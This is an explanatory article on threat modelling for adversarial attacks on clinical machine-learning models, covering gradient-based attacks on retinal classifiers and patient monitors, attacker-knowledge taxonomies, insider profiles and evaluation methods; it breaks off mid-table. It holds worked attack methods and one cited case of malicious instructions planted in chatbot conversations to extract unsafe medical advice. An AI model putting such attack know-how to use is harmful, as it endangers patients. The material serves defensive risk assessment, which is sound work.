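# How an attacker's knowledge changes the success of adversarial attacks on healthcare AI

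## Attacks on clinical models and the four kinds of knowledge

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input or training data, intended to make the model err. In medicine, the data might be a scan or bedside monitor readings, and the error might be a missed disease or a false alarm. How often an attack works depends partly on what the attacker knows about the model and the clinical system around it, so anyone judging a model's exposure needs some idea of how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker.

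A classifier can screen for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes, by using a photograph of the back of the eye to determine whether a patient needs a referral. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built such a classifier by retraining ResNet-50, a standard image network, on public retinal photographs. It classified 91.0% of the test photographs correctly. They then altered each photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, using the classifier's internals to calculate the alteration. The classifier got every altered photograph wrong, with an average confidence of 100%.

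They also ran the attack without using those internals, by training a second network of the same design, calculating the alterations on that one, and feeding the altered photographs to the first. The first network's accuracy was 0.01%. More recent work, such as *No Evidence of Disease*, applies this kind of manipulation to models that write whole reports on chest CT scans.

### Four things an attacker may know

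*Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (Newaz, Haque and colleagues, 2020) studies a different sort of target, a simulated monitoring system that combines readings from eight medical devices and classifies the patient into one of eleven states. It lists four things that an attacker may know, wholly or in part. The table gives each one for this monitor and, by extension, for the retinal classifier.

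| Knowledge | Patient monitor | Retinal screening |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | The range each device normally produces, such as a blood oxygen saturation of 94% or more | What photographs from this clinic's cameras and patients usually look like |
| System architecture | How many devices there are and how their readings vary together | Which camera sends to which server, and what checks the image on the way |
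| Output labels | The states the model can report, such as sleeping, stress or abnormal oxygen level | "Refer" and "do not refer" |
| Model type | A decision tree, a random forest or a neural network | A ResNet-50 network |

Newaz and colleagues use "architecture" to mean the devices and the links between them, whereas most machine-learning papers use it to mean the layout of a neural network, which belongs under model type in this list. Knowing the model type is also much less than knowing the model, since an attacker who knows only that a hospital runs a random forest has none of the values the forest learned from its training data.

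Attackers who know more of these four things plausibly succeed more often, but each item needs checking separately because its value can change from one clinical task to the next. Newaz and colleagues did not test this directly, since they never varied the four items one at a time. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) treats full knowledge as the worst case and expects real attackers to face more constraints. In the retinal result, losing access to the classifier's internals barely reduced the attack's success. On photographs of skin lesions in the same study, the same loss mattered a good deal, with the classifier's accuracy at 0% when the attacker used the target's internals and 37.9% when the attacker worked from the second network.

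### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

An evasion attack, such as the retinal attack, alters the inputs to a trained model. A poisoning attack alters the training data, for instance by adding mislabelled photographs, so that the trained model makes errors on unaltered inputs.

An attack can be targeted or untargeted. Newaz and colleagues give the example of a patient with high blood pressure. An untargeted attack succeeds if the monitor reports any other condition, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it reports a particular one, such as an abnormal oxygen level. The distinction disappears when a model has only two labels, because only one wrong answer is possible. This is one reason why results on yes-or-no screening models do not fully apply to a monitor with eleven states.

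Security researchers also sort attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, the numbers set during training. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of its internals, and a grey-box attack falls anywhere in between. Authors use these terms differently. Finlayson and colleagues called their second retinal attack black-box, but grey-box is the better term because the attacker knew an important fact about the target, its architecture, which the stand-in network shared.

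A surrogate is a model the attacker holds and uses in place of the target to craft an attack. An attack transfers if it also works on the target. Finlayson and colleagues thought medicine might be unusually vulnerable to transfer because most successful medical imaging models came from the same few pretrained networks and developers tend to publish their models' designs. An attacker can also learn about the target by querying it, which means sending it inputs and observing its outputs.

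### Why the attacker needs a gradient

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define an adversarial example as an input $\hat{x} = x + \delta$ for which

$$f_\theta(\hat{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon .$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $\delta$ the change, $f_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$, and $y$ the correct label. The distance $d$ measures the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Most work on images limits the change to each pixel separately. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.02 means no pixel changes by more than 2% of its range.

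The attacker's problem is which way to push each pixel. The fast gradient sign method answers it in one step:

$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The loss $L$ grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss changes as each input value increases. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss.

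A model with two inputs is small enough to do by hand. Suppose an invented alarm model reads heart rate $x_1$ and blood oxygen $x_2$, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and estimates the probability that a patient is deteriorating:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.6 .$$

The alarm sounds when $p$ is at least 0.5. A patient who really is deteriorating ($y = 1$) has $x = (0.6,\ 0.5)$, which gives $z = 0.2$ and $p = 0.55$, so the alarm sounds. For a logistic model with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is $(p - y)$ times the weights:

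$$\nabla_x L = (0.55 - 1)\times(3,\,-2) = (-1.35,\ +0.90).$$

The sign is minus for heart rate and plus for oxygen, so with a budget of 0.1 the attacker lowers the heart rate to 0.5 and raises the oxygen to 0.6. This gives $z = -0.3$ and $p = 0.43$, and the alarm does not sound.

That gradient is computed from the weights 3 and −2, so the method needs them or some substitute. An attacker who guessed the signs would have four combinations to choose from, and the three wrong ones leave $p$ at 0.52, 0.57 and 0.67, so the alarm still sounds. A surrogate with weights of 2 and −1 would have worked as well as the real model because its signs are the same, but one with the wrong sign for oxygen would have failed. The attacker could also find each sign by querying the model with one reading slightly changed and checking whether $p$ rises or falls.

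Any nurse could guess the signs in this example, since a fast heart rate and low oxygen are both worrying, but nobody could guess them for the pixels of a photograph. Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker has an invisible budget of 0.02 per input. With every sign right, $z$ moves by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2, enough to take $p$ from 0.73 to 0.27. With random signs, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical movement is 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, which is a hundred times smaller and barely changes $p$.

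Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, repeats the step. Dong and colleagues write it as

$$\hat{x}^{\,t+1} = \Pi_{\mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon)}\Big(\hat{x}^{\,t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\hat{x}^t} L(\hat{x}^{\,t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The attacker takes a small step of size $\alpha$, recalculates the gradient at the new point, and steps again. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. With steps of 0.04, the alarm patient moves to (0.56, 0.54), then (0.52, 0.58), then (0.48, 0.62), and the projection returns the last point to (0.50, 0.60). The single step ended at the same point because the gradient's signs never change in such a simple model. In a deep network the signs change between steps, and the extra steps make the attack more effective. Finlayson and colleagues used PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.02 for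 the retinal attack.

### Three measures that do not compare

Studies measure the damage from these attacks in three main ways. The accuracy drop is the number of percentage points of accuracy a model loses under attack, so a fall from 90% to 60% is a drop of 30 points. The targeted success rate is the share of attempts that produce the label the attacker wanted. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means one no better than chance, and 0 means a completely reversed one. The retinal classifier's AUC was 0.910 on clean photographs, 0.000 under the white-box attack and 0.002 under the surrogate attack.

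Accuracy drops and targeted success rates are not directly comparable. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 patient records correctly, an attacker might pick 50 of those 900 and seek a particular wrong label for each. If the attacker gets that label for 40 records and the other ten stay correct, the targeted success rate is 80%, but the model's accuracy drops by only 4 points. Newaz and colleagues report a largest accuracy drop of 32.27 points and a largest targeted success rate of 20.43%. This does not show that targeted attacks were two-thirds as effective, because the researchers ran them on only a portion of the data.

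AUC can also diverge from the other measures because it ignores the threshold at which a model raises the alarm. Suppose a model gives every healthy patient a score of 0.3 and every sick patient 0.8, with a threshold of 0.5. An attacker who lowers all the sick patients' scores to 0.4 makes the model miss every case of disease, but the AUC is still a perfect 1 because 0.4 is above 0.3. In the surrogate attack on skin images, by contrast, the AUC fell to 0.071, an almost complete reversal of the ranking, while more than a third of the individual answers were still right. A published figure is of little use to an assessor without the clean accuracy, the threshold and the share of records that the attacker altered.

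### Why anyone would bother

Money is the obvious motive. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before paying for a procedure. A doctor who earns a fee per procedure could then alter borderline images so that the algorithm always agrees. Doctors already commit this kind of fraud without AI, and they cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. Conversely, if a positive retinal reading obliged an insurer to cover eye surgery, the insurer could save money by hiding mild disease.

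In 2018 this was speculation, but part of it has now happened. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot that uses AI in coverage decisions for Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. One 83-year-old Knowles interviewed had been refused part of a back procedure three times before learning that AI had made the decision.

More money is at stake in drug trials. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. If a model measured tumours on a trial's scans, a sponsor could shift the result without visibly changing an image. Other attackers may want to cause disruption rather than make money. Mickael Tordjman, who led a study of AI-generated X-rays, warned in The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* (2026) that hackers inside a hospital network could plant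 images to "cause widespread clinical chaos". His study concerned wholly synthetic X-rays, but the same motive applies to adversarial attacks.

Finlayson and colleagues give a reasonable explanation of why a fraudster might use gradients to alter a patient's scan when swapping in another patient's is much easier. Retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer can catch a swap by comparing the new image with the patient's earlier ones. A slightly altered image of the right patient passes that check.

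### Has it happened?

Searches of news and incident reports to November 2026 found no documented adversarial attack on a deployed clinical model. Researchers also write as if they know of none. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) noted that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside the laboratory. Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) stresses that its researcher's poisoning scenarios are hypothetical, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) still describes what an attack "could theoretically" do.

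The closest real event to an attack on a clinical model became public in November 2026. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to take full control of a university server by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a free tool for annotating medical images with AI assistance. People use such tools to make the labels from which models learn, so control of the server could give an intruder the access that poisoning requires. But the summary in Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* describes a break-in at universities and mentions no altered images or labels and no clinical model.

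Several other items look like incidents but should not be counted as incidents in a risk assessment. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, an unsigned page, describes a "confirmed" attack on chest X-ray software at an NHS trust in May 2026. It names neither the trust nor the vendor, and searches found no second source for it. AI Incident Database's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) is a real register entry, but the patients were simulated, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's article of the same title (2026). The researchers planted malicious instructions in 216 test conversations with chatbots and got unsafe advice in 94.4% of them. A case closer to practice comes from HiddenLayer (2026), a security company that reports a serious weakness in a note-taking assistant that documented visits for more than two million patients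 a week. HiddenLayer's own researchers found the weakness, which is not evidence that an attacker used it.

None of this rules out that an attack has taken place. A careful assessor would also check the device reports of the US Food and Drug Administration, the hazard reports of the patient-safety organisation ECRI, and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Even those might miss a competent attack, because the altered image looks normal and the wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Clinical AI makes many such mistakes without an attacker. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool's false diagnosis ended up in an NHS patient's records, and mentioned no attacker. Unless the hospital has kept a trustworthy copy of the original input, it may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

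## Recording what each insider and outsider knows

With no confirmed attacks to count, an assessor has to work out who could carry one out and what that person would need to know. The assessor can record this in a threat model, which states an attacker's goal, knowledge and access. Many published threat models reduce the knowledge part to one word, such as "black-box", that can describe very different attackers. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) cites two papers with black-box attackers as an example. In one, the attacker knows every feature (input value) the model uses, while in the other, the attacker has only the raw data from which the developers compute those features.

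### The FAIL model

Suciu and colleagues replace the single word with four entries whose initials spell FAIL. The table gives their questions for each entry, reworded slightly.

| Entry | What it records | Questions for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The inputs the attacker can read | Which inputs could the developer keep secret? Could the attacker get their exact values? |
| Algorithm | The learning method the attacker can use to craft the attack | Does the attacker know the kind of model? The training method? The weights? |
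| Instances | The labelled training examples the attacker holds | Does the attacker have all of the training set, part of it or none? Do the examples suffice to train a good surrogate? |
| Leverage | The inputs the attacker can change | Which ones? What else changes as a side effect? |

Leverage is the odd one out because it concerns what the attacker can do. It can decide the outcome even when the attacker knows everything else. In the invented alarm model from the previous section, an attacker silenced the alarm by changing both heart rate and blood oxygen. Suppose instead that the attacker knows every weight but can reach only the oxygen sensor. Raising oxygen from 0.5 to 0.6 gives

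$$z = 3(0.6) - 2(0.6) - 0.6 = 0,$$

so $p$ is exactly 0.5 and the alarm still sounds. An attacker who could reach only the heart rate would succeed, since lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 gives $z = -0.1$ and $p = 0.475$.

The question about side effects matters for bedside monitors because many readings depend on one another. If an attacker lowers the reported heart rate but leaves the ECG trace alone, the two no longer match, and a simple check could catch this.

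Suciu and colleagues were thinking mainly of security software. Their example, a commercial malware detector, is neither white-box nor black-box because its design is public, its training data is private, and only some of its features are known. Many clinical products are probably similar, with a published network trained partly on private scans. The researchers also tested what an attacker loses when each entry is reduced, using an image classifier and a malware detector.

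### How the lists line up

Newaz and colleagues list four kinds of knowledge, which fit only roughly into FAIL. The table also includes the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which many assessors will see in official documents.

| 2020 list | FAIL | NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | Instances, partly features | Grey-box example: data distributed like the training data |
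| System architecture | Partly features | No separate entry |
| Output labels | No entry | No separate entry |
| Model type | Algorithm | Grey-box example: architecture known, weights unknown |
| No entry | Leverage | Control of test data or training data |
| No entry | Query limit, as a constraint on the attack | Query access |

Knowledge of the data distribution includes knowledge of features, such as knowing that blood oxygen normally reads 94% or more, and knowledge of instances, such as having ten thousand real readings. Knowledge of instances is much more useful for training a surrogate model.

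In their 2020 list, Newaz and colleagues put what the attacker can change under data distribution instead of giving it a separate entry. They say that an attacker who knows a device's range may alter a value within some threshold. The list would therefore describe a manufacturer's engineer and a nurse identically if both knew the range, even though only the nurse can touch the sensor on the patient's finger.

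FAIL has no entry for the set of labels. It assumes that the attacker can name the wrong label they want, and otherwise includes labels only as part of the training examples. This matters little for a retinal classifier that outputs "refer" or "do not refer". But if a monitor has eleven states, an attacker who does not know that "abnormal oxygen level" is one of them cannot target it. A clinical threat model therefore needs FAIL's four entries plus one for labels. It also needs one for the system around the model, because FAIL has no place for facts such as which server checks an image on its way from the camera.

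The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, model, test data or source code; the ability to query; and "label limit". Label limit concerns poisoning, and records whether the attacker can choose the labels on the training examples they plant. An assessor could easily mistake it for the missing entry on labels.

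The NIST scheme has only three levels of attacker knowledge (white-box, grey-box and black-box), and NIST refers readers to Suciu and colleagues' FAIL scheme for classifying the grey-box level. The two schemes therefore work well together, since NIST's terms suit a summary for a regulator or a board and FAIL's entries can hold the supporting detail.

NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces that are open for normal use. This is true of a public cloud service, but an outsider usually has no interface to a model that runs inside a hospital.

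### Knowledge apart from access

A nurse may be able to alter a reading, by moving a sensor or typing a number, but know nothing about the model. An academic may know the network, the training set and every published attack on it but have no access to patient data. Neither can do much alone. If a threat model gives each of them a single "capability" rating, readers can't tell that the nurse lacks knowledge and the academic lacks access.

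*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) defines knowledge as what the attacker knows or can see, and capability as what the attacker can alter. Queries don't fit neatly into either category, because sending one is a form of access but the answer adds to the attacker's knowledge. The simplest solution is to record queries under access and note how many the person could send and what comes back. The answer may be a label alone, a label with a confidence score, or an explanation such as a heat map of the image regions that mattered. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, counts access to explanations as a separate capability because attackers can use explanations to improve other attacks.

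Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind the six most-studied attacks. All six attacks were possible somewhere in the sample, but the research assumed that attackers could alter more of the training data and send more queries than most of these organisations would allow. Organisations generally allowed people either to query a model and see its outputs or to do neither. Because the respondents came from many industries, the survey gives a hospital assessor a reason to check these assumptions, but its figures may not apply to hospitals.

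Chang and colleagues note that attackers who work together may gain knowledge and capabilities that none of them had alone. They expect this especially of insurers, who may have the most money at stake but little access of their own. If the nurse and the academic above are friends, the threat model should include a row for what they know and can do together.

### Six people to profile

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) starts with a questionnaire about one system and one type of attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. The system's owner answers the security questions on a scale from zero to one, and software then ranks the possible attacks. Using a separate form for each type of attacker is worth copying even without the software. A written entry such as "knows the network type from a 2024 journal article" is more useful to a reviewer than a score of 0.6, because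 the reviewer can check it.

A *vendor engineer* usually knows the most about the model. Chang and colleagues say that researchers typically treat companies that host models as "honest-but-curious", meaning that they might look at confidential data but would not tamper with the model. That assumption may be fair for a company, but it is weaker for each of its employees. An engineer who can replace the model's weights doesn't need adversarial examples. Engineers who leave the company lose their access but keep most of their knowledge.

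The *hospital data scientist* knows the local patients, the servers and the model's errors on local cases, but may never have seen the weights. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes similar insiders, including data analysts, research coordinators and radiology technicians. It assumes that they can contribute training data as part of their job and know roughly what kind of model is in use, but cannot touch its code. The attack scenarios are hypothetical, though the job descriptions seem realistic.

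A *clinician who bills* for procedures has access to inputs and can query the model through ordinary work. After a few hundred patients, an observant doctor learns which borderline images the model refers. As further evidence of the fraud motive, Chang and colleagues cite a US case with 193 defendants, 76 of them doctors, nurse practitioners or other medical professionals, and $1.6 billion in losses. They cite it as healthcare fraud, not as an attack on a model.

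A *partner site* takes part in federated learning, in which several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains the current model on its own patients' data and sends the changes to a central server. Usually every partner receives the model's weights in each round, so it has close to white-box knowledge of the model. Abtahi and colleagues assume that a compromised partner can alter its own data and updates but cannot inspect anyone else's records.

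*Patients* generally have no access to the system unless they supply the data themselves, as in telemedicine, according to Chang and colleagues. Some might want to hide a stigmatized condition, while others might exaggerate their illness to move up a surgical waiting list.

An *outside intruder* starts with public information and then breaks in. Chang and colleagues mention known weaknesses in hospital image archives and in old versions of Windows that many hospitals still run, and emails that trick staff into installing malware. Once inside, the intruder may have the same access as the data scientist but understand much less about what the data mean.

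### Where the knowledge comes from

Much of what an attacker needs is public. A journal article often names the network and describes the training set. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of many devices it allows onto the market, and these commonly give the intended use, the type of input and the possible outputs, which cover the labels and part of the system architecture. If a vendor started from publicly available weights, an outsider can start from the same ones, although the vendor's weights will have changed in later training.

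An attacker can estimate the data distribution from public datasets. Newaz and colleagues built their eight-device monitor using public sources, including a diabetes database for glucose and another database for sleep, and an attacker could use the same sources. The match is rarely perfect, because a public dataset may come from other devices and patients, and its labels may differ. For example, public retinal photographs often carry one of five severity grades, so an attacker imitating a two-label product must also learn which grades count as "refer".

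Breaches can give attackers information that is not public. In 2025 Union Health System in Indiana reported that a breach had affected 263,000 of its patients, according to the Indiana Executive Council on Cybersecurity's *IECC Annual Cybersecurity Healthcare Report* (2026). The intruders had hacked its records supplier, Oracle Health, rather than Union Health itself. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) lists a breach that affected 3.8 million people at Medtronic, which makes the insulin pump in Newaz and colleagues' list of devices. These counts of people don't show whether design documents or model weights also leaked.

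### What breach statistics can and cannot support

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, counts 1,438 healthcare breaches. Outsiders were behind 81% of them and insiders behind 19%, or about 270. A third party was involved in 32%. Official US figures cover a different period and only the larger cases. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* records 663 breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 500 people. Together they affected about 243 million people, and hacking was the most common category.

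The 19% is an unreliable estimate of the chance that an attacker will be an insider, partly because the share varies between editions of Verizon's survey. The previous edition put insiders at 30%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare data breaches, by the numbers*. Many of the insiders counted also meant no harm. HIPAA Journal reports that sending data to the wrong recipient made up around 40% of incidents with a human cause, and that losses, for example of unencrypted devices, made up about 25%.

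The bigger problem is that all these figures count data breaches, not attacks on models. Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised. If a person altered a retinal photograph in a hospital archive and copied nothing, that would not be among the 1,438 breaches. At most, it would be one of the survey's 54 other healthcare incidents, and only if somebody noticed it.

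Outsiders often obtain what insiders have. Attackers took login credentials in 25% of the healthcare breaches, so it is reasonable to include a version of the intruder who holds a stolen staff login. There is no data, however, on how often such a person would attack a model.

### A completed example

Suppose a product screens people with diabetes for retinal damage. The vendor started with a freely downloadable ResNet-50 and trained it on public retinal photographs and private ones from three hospitals. Those hospitals still help retrain it every quarter through federated learning. In each clinic, a camera sends the photograph to the hospital's image archive, which forwards it to the vendor's server. The clinician sees "refer", "do not refer" or "retake photograph", along with a heat map. A journal article names the network and the public dataset, and a regulatory summary names the camera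 and the three outputs.

Starting with a row for what anyone could find out saves work, because the other rows then record only what each person knows beyond that. Here the data scientist works at a hospital that uses the product but does not help train it.

| Who | Inputs and system | Model | Training data | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Camera (regulatory summary) | ResNet-50 and its starting weights (article, download) | Public photographs (article) | All three (regulatory summary) |
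| Vendor engineer | Image preparation and server checks (design documents) | Final weights (code store) | Original private photographs, but not the quarterly ones | Score and threshold behind each label |
| Hospital data scientist | Archive and network (own work) | Nothing more | Similar local photographs, none from the training set | Local error rates |
| Billing clinician | Clinic routine (daily use) | Nothing more | Own patients' photographs | Which borderline cases the model refers |
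| Partner site | Image preparation (training software) | Current weights, every quarter | Its own share | Score behind each label |
| Patient | Nothing more | Nothing more | Nothing more | Own result |
| Outside intruder | Archive, after a break-in | Nothing more, unless the vendor or a partner leaks | Local photographs, after a break-in | Past results, after a break-in |

Access goes in a separate table.

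| Who | Can change inputs | Can change training data or model | Can query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor engineer | Yes, on the server | Yes | Without limit, sees scores |
| Hospital data scientist | Yes, in the archive | No | Test account, sees label and heat map |
| Billing clinician | Unverified: can staff edit a file before upload? | No | One per photograph, sees label and heat map |
| Partner site | Own patients only | Own data and updates | Without limit, on its own copy |
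| Patient | No | No | About once a year |
| Outside intruder | Only after a break-in | Only after a break-in at the vendor or a partner | Only with a stolen login |

The billing clinician knows little about the final model, but public sources supply the network, its starting weights and thousands of labelled photographs. These are enough to train a surrogate, as Finlayson and colleagues did, though the clinician's would be a rougher copy and the clinician would probably need a technically skilled accomplice. Whether this row describes a serious threat depends heavily on its one unverified cell. The assessor can fill it in by asking the camera's manufacturer, which is much cheaper than a robustness test, and the safe entry until then is "yes".

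The patient's row is almost empty, but it would gain entries if the vendor released a phone version, because patients could then take the photographs themselves and try as many as they liked. Each cell should therefore have a date, and the assessor should revisit the tables after a new publication, a breach, a product update or the departure of someone who knew the weights.

The same columns help a reader judge someone else's assessment. For each FAIL entry, Suciu and colleagues check whether a paper states a limit on the attacker and whether it tests the attack under that limit. They applied these checks to a paper by Carlini and others. That paper states that the attacker needs complete knowledge of the model, and it also tests the attack without the model's weights, so the algorithm entry passes both checks. It never discusses what the attacker knows about the features, so that entry is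 blank. The instances entry is irrelevant because the attack does not use the training set.

The 2020 monitoring study does less well on this test. Newaz and colleagues describe an attacker with partial knowledge of the data, the system and the model, but they class four of their five attack methods as white-box, which they define as having complete knowledge of the model. One of those four, HopSkipJump, works from the model's decisions and does not need its weights. An assessor who wanted to cite the study's results for a partly informed attacker would have to check what knowledge each attack used.

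## Measuring the effect of one piece of knowledge

The tables in the previous section list what each person knows, but not how much each piece of knowledge would help them. In the retinal attack, for example, an attacker without the weights did almost as well as one who had them. To measure how much a piece of knowledge helps, a tester has to change whether the attacker has it and keep everything else the same.

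Let $S(K)$ be the success rate of the best attack that uses only the knowledge in the set $K$. The value of item $i$ is then

$$v_i = S(K) - S(K \setminus \{i\}),$$

where $K \setminus \{i\}$ means everything in $K$ except $i$. If an attacker succeeds 90% of the time with full knowledge and 60% without the training data, the training data are worth 30 points.

Because $S(K)$ measures the best attack, and attackers can always ignore extra knowledge, it can't fall as $K$ grows. If a less informed attack does better in an experiment, the tester probably chose or ran the informed attack badly. This can easily happen because of gradient masking, in which a defence distorts a model's gradient without making the model any harder to fool. A white-box attack that follows the gradient then fails, while one crafted on a surrogate succeeds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and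 colleagues, 2019) treats a gradient-free attack beating a white-box one as strong evidence of gradient masking. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a defence needs both white-box and black-box tests. A simple fix when measuring the effect of knowledge is to let the fully informed attacker also try every less informed attack, and to count a success if any attack works.

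Evaluations should also give less informed attackers the best attack they could run. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a published comparison in which a newer attack appeared to beat an older one. That claim no longer held when the older attack could use surrogate models as well as queries.

### What to hold fixed

Every attacker should face the same trained model, with the same weights. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies two main factors in whether an attack transfers: the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. If the informed attacker gets a more vulnerable model than the uninformed attacker, the difference in their scores reflects both knowledge and vulnerability, and no statistical adjustment can separate the two afterwards.

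The test cases should also be the same, and the model should classify all of them correctly before the attack. The tester can then compare results patient by patient, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Suppose an attacker with full knowledge fools the model on 80 of 100 patients, and an attacker without the training data fools it on 72. If those 72 are all among the 80, chance would produce such a one-sided difference less than one time in a hundred. If the second attacker instead fails on 18 of the 80 but succeeds on ten others, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Those ten successes would also suggest that the full-knowledge attack was too weak.

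The attacker's goal has to stay fixed because an untargeted attack on an eleven-state monitor can succeed with any of ten wrong answers, while a targeted attack needs one specific wrong answer. The perturbation budget is harder to choose, since knowledge appears to make no difference when the budget is so large that every attacker succeeds or so small that none does. It is therefore better to test several budgets and plot the success rate against them. Carlini and colleagues advise increasing the budget until the attack succeeds every time, which also shows that the attack works.

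### Taking knowledge away

The tester should start with full knowledge, because if the white-box attack fails, the failure of a weaker attack can't show whether the missing knowledge mattered. The tester should then remove one item and state what the attacker uses in its place, since "no training data" could otherwise describe very different attackers in two studies. For example, an attacker without the weights might train a surrogate, and one without the training data might download a public dataset.

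An attacker can have partial knowledge of many items. Mahmood and colleagues gave their attacker 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 1% of the training data, and used the same images and, where possible, the same basic network throughout. An assessor can learn more from results at several levels than from a single comparison of full knowledge with none.

Removing one item at a time isn't enough, because one item can stand in for another. These invented figures for an attack on a retinal classifier show the problem:

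| The attacker has | Success |
|---|---|
| Weights and training photographs | 90% |
| Weights only | 90% |
| Training photographs only | 85% |
| Neither | 25% |

Taking away the photographs doesn't change the attack's success rate, and taking away the weights lowers it by 5 points. Taking away both lowers it by 65 points, because an attacker with the photographs can train a good surrogate and an attacker with the weights doesn't need one. A vendor who saw only the first two results might wrongly decide that neither item needs much protection. Testing four items singly and in pairs takes twelve runs: one with full knowledge, four with one item missing, six with two items missing, and one with random noise.

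An assessor who must decide whether to worry more about the billing clinician or the vendor engineer needs figures for partial knowledge. Carlini and colleagues would object to part of this exercise, because they hold that a defence should work even if the attacker knows exactly how it operates. They allow a defence to rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace the secret and an attacker can't work it out from queries. That is the right standard for anyone claiming that a defence is secure, but the assessor is asking a different question. The assessment should still include the full-knowledge figure, since it will apply if the secret leaks.

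### Noise and ordinary mistakes

An attacker who knows nothing about the model can still add random noise to its inputs. Suppose noise changes the model's answer for 25% of patients, because many of them are borderline cases, and a partly informed attack of the same size changes it for 30%. The attacker's knowledge then accounts for only 5 percentage points.

Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes on each test case and checking that they succeed less often than the white-box attack. This tests the white-box attack well, but it poorly estimates what an ignorant attacker can do, because picking the best of 10,000 attempts requires seeing the model's answer to each one. One random change per patient better represents an outsider with a single attempt.

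Testers also need to know how often the model is wrong without an attack. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested 3,500 combinations of medical dataset, network, attack and budget. They found that a budget 16 times larger barely raised attack success. For convolutional networks attacked through a surrogate, average success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. They conclude that success is largely unrelated to the size of the change.

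Ordinary error seems a more likely explanation. The networks had learned from everyday photographs and had no further training on the medical tasks, and Curl and colleagues counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success. A network guessing among the seven labels in their skin dataset would be wrong 86% of the time without an attack. They report neither the accuracy before the attack nor a noise control, so a reader can't tell how much of the "success" was ordinary error. Six different attack methods all scored between 80.5% and 81.4% in the black-box tests, a suspiciously narrow range that one would expect if none of them had much effect. A seventh method reached 92.3%, but it combined gradients from all the networks in a family, apparently including the target, in which case it wasn't a black-box attack.

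### The 2020 monitoring study

Newaz and colleagues list the four kinds of knowledge that an attacker on a patient monitor may have, so their results are the obvious place to look for the effect of each kind. Their eight simulated devices supply ten vital signs, which become fifteen input values. The eleven patient states are five diseases and six "activities", which oddly include heart attack and stroke as well as sleeping and walking. They trained four types of model on 70% of 17,000 records from public databases and tested them on the other 30%.

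The poisoning tests altered the patient's status in 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data. The last three columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | 10% altered | 20% altered | 30% altered |
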